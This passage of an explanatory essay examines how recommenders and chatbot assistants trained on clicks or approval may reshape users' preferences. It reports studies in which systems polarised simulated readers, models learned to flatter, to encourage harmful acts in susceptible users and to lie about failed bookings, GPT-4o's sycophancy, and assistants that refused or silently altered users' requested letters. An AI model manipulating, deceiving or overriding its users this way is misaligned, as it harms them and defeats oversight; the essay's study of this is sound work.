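Copying made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and made interests change more overall. Among equally accurate recommenders, copying caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive. It would be worrying if this were also true of much larger models, but a network with one hidden layer is weak evidence about them.

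The readership typically narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. A service can become more accurate in this way without any individual becoming more predictable. For example, suppose an app forecasts orders correctly 85% of the time for 50 customers and 25% of the time for another 50, giving an overall accuracy of 55%. If the second group stops using the app, accuracy rises to 85%, even though the remaining customers have not changed what they eat.

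The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so it is not evidence about real readers. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the drift without changing the score. That result depended on some of the settings; for example, the mix of readers had to change faster than their interests did.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through different copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices accuracy now to make its users easier to predict, another learner gets the benefit. In the tests with numbers and rewards, context swapping in most cases reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training. With ten learners and the shortest interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

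In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift when the researchers used population-based training, and without that method it mainly made learning worse. They think it failed because the copies of the readership drifted apart, so the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for another. A company that rotated versions of a dinner assistant among its customers could have the same problem, because a version that had adapted to customers who like burgers wouldn't be much use to customers who now eat soup.

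### User tampering

Researchers hadn't proposed building large recommenders through population-based training of small networks, so *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examined reinforcement learning, which platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt. User tampering is the paper's term for such a recommender manipulating people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement.

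A causal diagram in the paper shows how a recommendation can change a user's interests, which affect later clicks, which produce reward. This can happen even if the system has no explicit representation of those interests. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have identical records because they clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because he saw his friends in the photographs. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. The students' later clicks depend on their interests, which the log doesn't contain and a recommendation may change.

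Tampering is learnable if the system can increase its expected reward by influencing users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendations would differ from those of a hypothetical twin. The twin goes through the same training, but in a world where recommendations cannot affect preferences. This definition closely matches the distinction between incentivised and side-effect influence, because influence that training never rewarded would not change what the system recommends.

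In their simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever the recommender showed a partisan user an article from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

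It is easy to see why tampering could pay. If the recommender showed this user only left-wing articles, and their interests stayed the same, it would expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the chance of a left-wing click to 75%, it could show those first and expect:

8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks

A myopic recommender would not choose this strategy, because the first right-wing article has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing one. Q-learning can discover the strategy because it estimates the future reward from each choice as well as the immediate reward.

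Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists, so it followed their initial preferences. It also used the strategy on partisan users it had never encountered in training.

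The tampering strategy earned similar rewards to a simpler recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the one with the best results by that point. In this simulation, a company could therefore have avoided deliberate tampering with little loss of reward. Yet Q-learning produced tampering each time the researchers retrained the system. The comparison is imperfect because some of the random recommendations would also have polarised users by chance.

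As Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge, the simulation is highly abstract. They used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy in such a small problem. Large platforms would need versions that use neural networks, which lack that guarantee. Real people also change their politics for reasons unrelated to the last eight articles they saw. The experiment shows that a standard method can learn to change users when doing so is possible and increases its reward, but not how often these conditions hold outside a simulation.

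### Ammann and Carroll on personal assistants

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann extends the argument from recommenders to personal assistants. An assistant has to guess what people want, because nobody can specify their wishes for every situation. Ammann argues that it could therefore, without any malice, improve its measured performance by narrowing someone's tastes, so that a person who used to try new dishes now and then always asks for a burger and fries. She objects that the person loses some ability to decide what to value, and may end up with poorer values than before.

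Ammann expects people to become more predictable partly because, she argues, a firm that can steer its users will tend to steer them towards predictable behaviour, which it can profit from. As evidence, she cites studies in which recommenders favoured popular items and made what people saw more alike.

In a reply under the essay, Micah Carroll, who also worked on the study of Twitter timelines, disputes that AI systems will necessarily try to make people more predictable. He points out that most recommenders are myopic, so their training doesn't take account of how predictable the user will be next month.

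Maximising clicks can even have the opposite effect. Carroll's example is clickbait, which may get a click today but make the person less predictable later. If the delivery app uses a misleading photograph to lure the woman to a disappointing restaurant, she may click on the next striking photograph or ignore it, so the app's forecasts could well be worse than before.

Carroll attributes the findings on popularity and sameness mostly to side effects. He compares them to the arrival of television, which changed how people consume information although television sets had no goal of changing anything. He is more concerned about systems trained on long-term outcomes, which can learn to influence people because doing so raises the system's score. But making people predictable doesn't always raise that score. Training favours whatever user state leads to the highest score, which could be one where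 a person's wishes change constantly but the person responds well to almost anything the system does.

The woman could become such a person if she came to like surprises. She might accept any cuisine the assistant suggested, such as Peruvian on Monday and Georgian on Tuesday, and have no idea what she would want on Wednesday. Her choice of dish would be very hard to predict without a suggestion, but the assistant would score extremely well.

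Carroll also objects to the emphasis on profit. Even a benevolent company would have to tell its system which changes in a person's values are legitimate, and nobody knows how to do this precisely. An assistant trained on long-term results could exploit any mistake in the specification. Carroll expects advanced assistants to be trained this way because it could make them more capable than training them to imitate people would.

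Ammann largely agreed. She accepted that current recommenders are myopic in the way Carroll described, and conceded that her essay had not made clear that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction combined with the "economic logic" in which companies use it. She did not find this very reassuring, because she thought it extremely hard to keep AI models away from commercial pressure. She added that whether an influence is a side effect or incentivised depends partly on whether one looks at the model alone or at the wider system that uses it.

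The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that a company could reward behaviour that its model's training doesn't, through how it chooses between versions. A company might train each version of its recommender only on immediate clicks, then release several and keep the one whose customers order most over six months. It would be doing by hand the selection that population-based training automates. If one version happened to give customers habits that made them order more, the company would keep it, even though nobody had trained it to form those habits.

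It's unclear how strong this selection would be. In the simulated tests, the problem was worse with larger populations and more frequent copying, so selection would be weak at a company that compares three versions twice a year. But a comparison across millions of customers can detect a very small commercial advantage, including one that comes from changing people's habits.

### Predictable, easy to satisfy or engaged

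Carroll's objection is easier to assess if we separate three changes in a user. People may become easier to predict, easier to satisfy (in the limited sense that they accept more of what the system offers), or more engaged. In the simple app that showed one dish, narrower tastes caused all three changes. The table shows how the changes can diverge for a dinner assistant that makes one suggestion each time the woman opens the app.

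| The woman's state | Times she opens the app per month | Chance she accepts | Accuracy of the best forecast | Orders per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 60% | 60% | 6 |
| Tired of suggestions | 10 | 5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Easy to please | 10 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| Hooked on browsing | 24 | 50% | 50% | 12 |

The assistant predicts whether a user will accept its suggestions. If developers reward accurate predictions, the assistant scores best with a user who has grown tired of the suggestions, because "no" is nearly always the right prediction. If they reward the acceptance rate, it scores best with a user who is easy to please. If they reward total orders, it scores best with a user who is hooked on browsing, who is also the least predictable of the four users.

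Russell is right that a click-maximising system gains from predictable users if "predictable" means that the system can reliably find something they will click on. But predictability in general is not the goal. If a user's chance of clicking rises from 10% to 50%, the system gets five times as many clicks from her, even though the best forecast of whether she will click falls from 90% accurate to 50%.

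The simulations also support different parts of the claim. In the simulated news service, recommenders were scored on accuracy, and the method that copied accurate recommenders changed the readers more. Of the simulations, this one comes closest to showing that training rewards predictability. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their recommender for clicks, and it made partisan users more likely to accept articles from their own side. Those users became easier to satisfy and clicked more, but every session had 30 recommendations, so the simulation could not show whether people would also have spent more time on the service.

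### Evidence from real platforms

Some large platforms abandoned click-through as their main target well before Russell's book appeared. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched from click-through to watch time and session length around 2011 or 2012. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and watch time was a better sign that people found a video worth finishing. YouTube was also trying to make its advertising business work at scale at the time. It remains unresolved whether watch time is a better guide to satisfaction than clicks.

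This change weakens Russell's description of the industry, but it may strengthen his underlying worry. A myopic system, scored only on the immediate click, normally gets no credit for influencing how the user responds to the next recommendation. If the target is session length, a recommendation also gets credit for what the user watches afterwards, so a lasting effect on the user can raise the system's score.

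Some recent systems optimise for much longer-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Spotify uses to recommend podcasts according to how much people will engage with them over the following 60 days. Because each result takes two months to arrive, the method predicts it from the listening observed so far and updates the prediction as more days pass. In a randomised test on the live service, this did significantly better than a version without these updates, and it is now a core part of Spotify's recommender.

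Training a recommender on a longer period of listening can change which podcast it ranks first. Suppose a listener has a 60% chance of playing one show but would listen only once, and a 20% chance of playing another but would then listen on 30 of the next 60 days. The expected number of listening days is 0.6 for the first show and 0.2 × 30 = 6 for the second. A system trained on the initial play recommends the first show, while one trained on all 60 days recommends the second, which could become a habit.

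If the recommendation creates the habit, this is incentivised influence, because a change in the listener raises the system's score. It could still be excellent for the listener, who may have found a show she loves and would never have searched for. The 60-day total is the same whether the show changed her tastes or suited tastes she already had. Zhang and colleagues' method evaluates each recommendation separately rather than planning a sequence for one person, as the simulated political recommender did, so it is less suited to strategies that show someone unwelcome items now to gain from doing so later.

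Pinterest, where people save and browse images called pins, has also started to reward what happens after a recommendation. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, explain that they could not easily train on whether people return, because returns are infrequent, come late and may have little to do with any one pin. They trained on later actions in the same session instead. One of their rewards is:

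reward = Σ γⁱ⁻¹ × rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the value of the user's action, such as saving or downloading a pin, at the i-th step after the recommendation, and γ makes later steps count for less. For example, if a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, saves at the first and third steps give a reward of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A pin that leads to a click and nothing else has a reward of zero. The company also penalises pins that people open and abandon almost immediately, which should discourage clickbait.

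To choose these rewards, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase in use. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% of whom were active on at least three days in each of the next two. After the researchers adjusted for how many pins people had seen, those who had brief contact with many categories were less likely to show this increase, while those who explored different categories more deeply were more likely to.

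Pinterest's figures suggest that the best users are not simply those with the narrowest tastes. Someone who has seriously explored gardening, ceramics and Korean cooking is probably harder to predict than someone who looks only at kitchens, so the figures offer some support for Carroll's view that a longer horizon need not favour predictability. However, they are correlations among people who rarely used the service, and they don't show what happens to tastes over years. Wang and colleagues also treat longer sessions as a step towards retention, so a system trained this way could still favour people who have trouble leaving.

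In randomised tests, the new rewards consistently improved engagement and retention, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications. These results and Spotify's are good evidence that training on longer-term outcomes can increase engagement. They are much weaker evidence that it changes what people want, because better matches to existing tastes would also increase engagement.

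Evidence that people become easier to predict on real platforms is also indirect. In the Spotify experiment, personalised podcast recommendations made each listener's choices less varied, and therefore probably easier to forecast. But the experiment compared them with recommendations of popular podcasts, so it can't show whether training had rewarded the narrowing. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations based on real datasets, though here too the narrowing can arise as a side effect. When simulated users relied on recommendations at a fixed rate and the recommenders periodically retrained, each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender and dataset.

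*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a temporary content moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the effect continued after it ended. The evidence suggests the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and then changed the mix of categories in their feeds. Nobody had trained it to produce that outcome. The experiment doesn't show that people's preferences changed, since the campaign may have helped the recommender detect interests they already had.

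Published evidence from real recommenders doesn't yet show that a system has learned to make people predictable because training rewarded it for doing so, or that training has made people easier to satisfy by changing their tastes. This is partly because few outsiders can run the necessary experiment. A platform could randomly assign some users to a recommender trained on immediate responses and others to one trained on two months of use, then show everyone the same unranked menu after half a year. If both groups' choices had narrowed equally, the longer training target would probably not be responsible. If only the second group's choices had narrowed, Russell's worry would have much better support. If the second group chose more varied items, as seems possible from Pinterest's figures, training on long-term use would have made people harder to predict.

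## Language-model assistants trained on user approval

Chatbot developers can tell little from users' behaviour about whether an answer helped. Someone who asks about a tax form may close the window because the answer solved the problem or because it was useless. Developers therefore ask people to judge answers and train software to predict those judgements. They use approval as the measure of success, much as developers of recommenders use clicks and listening time.

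### From ratings to behaviour

The usual method starts with paid raters, who see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. A common formula turns two scores into a prediction:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that she has spent this month's savings on takeaways again. The chatbot could reassure her that she works hard and deserves a treat (answer A), or point out that she has put off her deposit by a month and offer to go through the figures with her (answer B). If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula fits their choices when A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

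Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce high-scoring answers. They commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to stop the assistant drifting into strange text that happens to score well:

objective = average score − β × drift

Drift measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed, and β sets the size of the penalty. Maximising this objective multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the original model gave A and B equally often, the odds of A against B become 1.5^(1/β) to 1.

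| Penalty β | How often the trained assistant gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The reward model predicts the raters perfectly in every row. But when the penalty is weak, nearly everyone gets the reassuring answer, although 40% of raters preferred the other one.

Much of the data may also come from a few raters. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes one project in which five contractors supplied half the data, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues expected companies to move towards learning from each user's own feedback, until there might be as many versions of ChatGPT as users.

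*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists other reasons companies want users' feedback: it costs nothing, it keeps arriving, and satisfied users are good for business. Users rarely compare two answers, but some newer training methods can learn directly from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a separate reward model. These methods still optimise for approval, though they predict it only implicitly.

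### Where assistants differ from recommenders

Much of this resembles how recommender systems are trained. A company can release an assistant, record users' reactions, retrain it and release it again, or train it against simulated users. Williams and colleagues point out that developers of recommender systems routinely do both.

Unlike a recommender, which can only choose from a catalogue, an assistant writes a new answer for each person. If the woman rejects the burger, a delivery app can offer her another dish, but an assistant can ask why, remember the reason and come back with a better argument. Jones and Bergen (2024) list several such means of influence in their review of research on persuasion, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. A chatbot can draw out information through questions, hold back an argument until it knows enough to present it well, and frame the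 same choice differently for different people. That chatbots can do these things doesn't show that any particular assistant uses them against its users.

Open-ended advice is also harder to check than a recommendation. People find out whether they like a recommended film by watching it, but a person told that they were right to stop speaking to their brother may never learn whether the advice was good. When an assistant acts for a user, the user often sees only its report. If the assistant falsely reports that it has booked a table, the user can give it a thumbs-up hours before finding out that there is no booking.

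Finally, a user's feedback comes with information about the user, so a model can adapt to that person's weaknesses in conversation. When a model answers paid raters, it usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

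The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

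OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with other changes, including attempts to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

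Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the existing signals score a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts that gap by 0.12 in favour of flattery. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores 0.08 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to push the model towards it.

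The explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the post gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the problem. It also isn't entirely clear how new the practice was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the update to be the first with an additional reward of this kind. In a comment collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

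Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such measures, so the test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions.

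Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its published rules for models already discouraged sycophancy, so the failure was in the training and testing.

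In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people come to regret flattery after a few weeks. But it could also reward the assistant for changing what satisfies people, the problem Carroll raised about training on long-term outcomes.

### Training on simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had shown in simulations that training on user feedback could teach a model behaviour much worse than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. It held conversations with users played by other language models, which also rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

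| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
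| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved almost faultlessly, except in some of its advice about trying harmful things. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few training cycles.

In the therapy chats, the model mostly went along with what users already wanted. In the conversations about smoking, it changed what users did to get better ratings later, which is closer to user tampering by recommenders, though Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the set-up was unrealistic.

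Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version of the therapy chats in which only 2% of users would. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the others implied independence. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible, so it could pick up on other differences between users.

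The arithmetic of the reward explains why. In this example, the approval rates are invented:

| Strategy | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

Singling out the susceptible users scores highest of the strategies in the table, though it adds only 1.2 percentage points. This strategy is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect it either, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

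The researchers tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second was to have another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter is less likely to catch this, and users are less likely to object to it.

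Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning where the user could not see it. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful answers as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model arrives at an answer, so this is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. But a developer who checked the reasoning for bad intentions might find only good ones.

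Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. But no real person gave feedback in any of these experiments, and the conversations had at most two steps. Training on longer conversations became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiments show that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but they do not show how many real users would reward it.

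Evidence from real people has since grown, but it doesn't yet fill that gap. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found in the same period that training on human approval taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. The GPT-4o update, whose training included user feedback, then led to unwanted behaviour in a deployed product, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) also shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information to others.

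*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much those tactics change people's beliefs and behaviour. This distinction matters because a company might remove the ineffective tactics and keep the effective ones. The experiments do not test whether the models learned these tactics from training on user approval.

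### What agreeable advice does to people

An agreeable assistant may affect its users' judgement even without targeting anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, and the version published in *Science* (2026) added an experiment.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. In an example described by the technology site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree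 in a park with no bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

These rates cover only answers that clearly took a side, and many answers to general questions did not. Reddit's voters are not always right. The tests date from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

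The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who received critical ones.

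| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Neither the tone of a reply nor its label significantly altered these effects. The sycophantic chatbot's answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effects.

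In the live chat, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were about as likely to call it objective or fair as people who spoke to the critical chatbot were to say the same of theirs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on such ratings would tend to favour sycophancy. Training can turn even a modest preference among users into a consistent habit in the model, as the formula for β above shows.

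In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and the experiment can't show how either group would have compared with people who spoke to a balanced adviser or to nobody. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

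"Dependence" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured, which was whether participants, after one conversation, intended to use a chatbot again. The researchers did not observe whether participants returned or apologised. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worried people would lose the skills to handle difficult social situations. Her experiments make this worry reasonable, but a loss of skill would take months to appear, and detecting it would need a different study.

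### When memory holds people to their past

An assistant that remembered the woman's decision to save could mention it when she asks for reassurance about the burgers. But an assistant can also infer from a stored profile which views she would like it to confirm. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2026) found that memory profiles of users can amplify agreement, as Yang (2026) notes in *When History Overrides Intent*. OpenAI had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

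Yang's own study, from October 2026, describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant uses its accumulated understanding of a user to override their current instruction without their permission. In one of the public complaints Yang collected, a user asked a chatbot for one last image prompt. The chatbot listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, accused the user of procrastinating and refused.

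Users can welcome a refusal if they gave the assistant permission in advance. A programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was following the user's own rule rather than a theory about the user, as was an assistant that obeyed a request for no burgers on weekdays.

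Yang tested six models in a simulated ten-round conversation. The user, an executive, discussed removing an employee, Alex, and then asked for an email that reversed the position the conversation had reached, in most versions by offering Alex the job back. The models supplied the email or announcement in 197 of 270 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always did, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in only 4 of its 45 runs, usually asking the user to explain or reconsider first. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test complied all 130 times, so the history caused the resistance.

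Some models complied but made changes that nobody had asked for, such as adding an apology, in 71 of the 197 texts. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 runs. In 36, it wrote an email that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

To find out how people respond, Yang gave 360 participants an imaginary investment of $10,000. They worked with an assistant on a letter in favour of the investment, then learned that another investor had pulled out. They chose to withdraw too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies followed a script that differed between groups.

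| The assistant's response | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Questioned it using their own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
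| Wrote a suspension letter without saying so | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

A suspension kept the investment pending. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have changed their minds or adopted what they had just done as their preference. Participants rated this assistant as no more likely to question their decision than the one that did as they asked. They did notice when the assistant challenged them openly, and everyone in those groups who sent a letter sent the one they had requested.

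Resistance can be reasonable. A good colleague might well query a sudden reversal of an important decision, especially since the simulated executive gave no reason for it. Participants in Yang's experiment were also unsettled to begin with, as 43% of those whose assistant complied ended up preferring suspension. But even asking permission to comment reduced the number of letters sent. Yang suggests keeping such pauses for decisions with high enough stakes, and disclosing any important change outside the letter.

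Yang studied histories within one long conversation and did not test memory that persists across conversations, which might cause the same problem. The study also doesn't show whether approval training contributes to the problem. A model trained only to please users would presumably have written the requested letter.

### Predicting the next action

Developers can train a model on records of what people do on a screen or in their apps, instead of asking them what they approve of. A record might show that someone opened an email from a supplier, copied a date and switched to the calendar. The developers hide the next step, have the model predict it, and count how often the prediction matches what the person did. An assistant could then use the prediction to create the calendar entry before the person asks.

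Accuracy depends heavily on which actions the record contains. Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of 900 routine actions, such as scrolling or returning to the inbox, but only 20% of 100 decisions, such as whether to accept an invitation. It gets 720 + 20 = 740 of the 1,000 right, an accuracy of 74%, but is wrong about four in five decisions. As with interruptions, a serious mistake, such as predicting "send" when the person saved a draft, also lowers accuracy by the same amount as a trivial one.

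A person may not want help with a step that an assistant correctly predicts, or may not endorse that step on reflection. If the woman opens the delivery app after every late meeting, a next-action model will learn to open it for her. On the evening she means to delete the app, she still has to open it first to check whether a refund is pending, so the model's prediction is correct. But if the assistant then placed her usual order, it would be doing the opposite of what she had decided.

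### Is approval a better guide than clicks?

Thumbs-up ratings seem to be better evidence of what users value than clicks or viewing time. People click on impulse and leave videos running, but they rate an answer deliberately. They can also use a rating to disapprove of something that held their attention, which they can't do with a click. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a company that ignored these ratings would miss complaints.

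The objection is right that approval adds information, and users can judge the answers to many requests well. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and sees it work has checked the answer before rating it.

But a deliberate judgement can still be badly informed. In the simulated booking conversations, users approved because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought about their ratings but still preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. They could judge how the answer made them feel, but not what their friend would have said. Manipulation can also be hard to recognise. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbot replies that subtly steer users towards particular choices or keep them talking, and Yang cites research in which people mistook some manipulative behaviour for ordinary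 help.

Timing causes part of the problem. The woman is likely to give a thumbs-up on the evening she is told she deserves her takeaways. If the assistant asked her a month later, with her bank statement in front of her, she might prefer the answer that mentioned the deposit. But developers would get far fewer ratings this way, and would find it harder to tell which answer each rating reflected. And if the assistant had persuaded her during that month that saving was pointless, she would still give it a thumbs-up.

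## What counts as a loss of autonomy and how it is measured

A thumbs-up shows that the woman is content with a decision, but not whether the decision was her own. To judge that, we need an account of autonomy, and philosophers have proposed several.

To compare them, suppose the assistant orders the woman a lentil salad at noon every working day, and it is always what she would have ordered herself. The assistant's predictions are perfect, and nobody has lied to her.

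### Three accounts and one lunch

On one view, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own. In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 version, this depends on whether they want to act on the desires that move them. The salad is the woman's own choice if she wants it and is glad to be someone who eats the same thing without thinking about it. But if she wishes she were more adventurous and never gets round to cancelling, she is following a desire she would rather not have, even though the assistant predicted it correctly.

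Gerald Dworkin emphasises the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On his account, the woman doesn't need to reflect on every salad, but she must still be able to ask herself whether she wants this arrangement and act on the answer.

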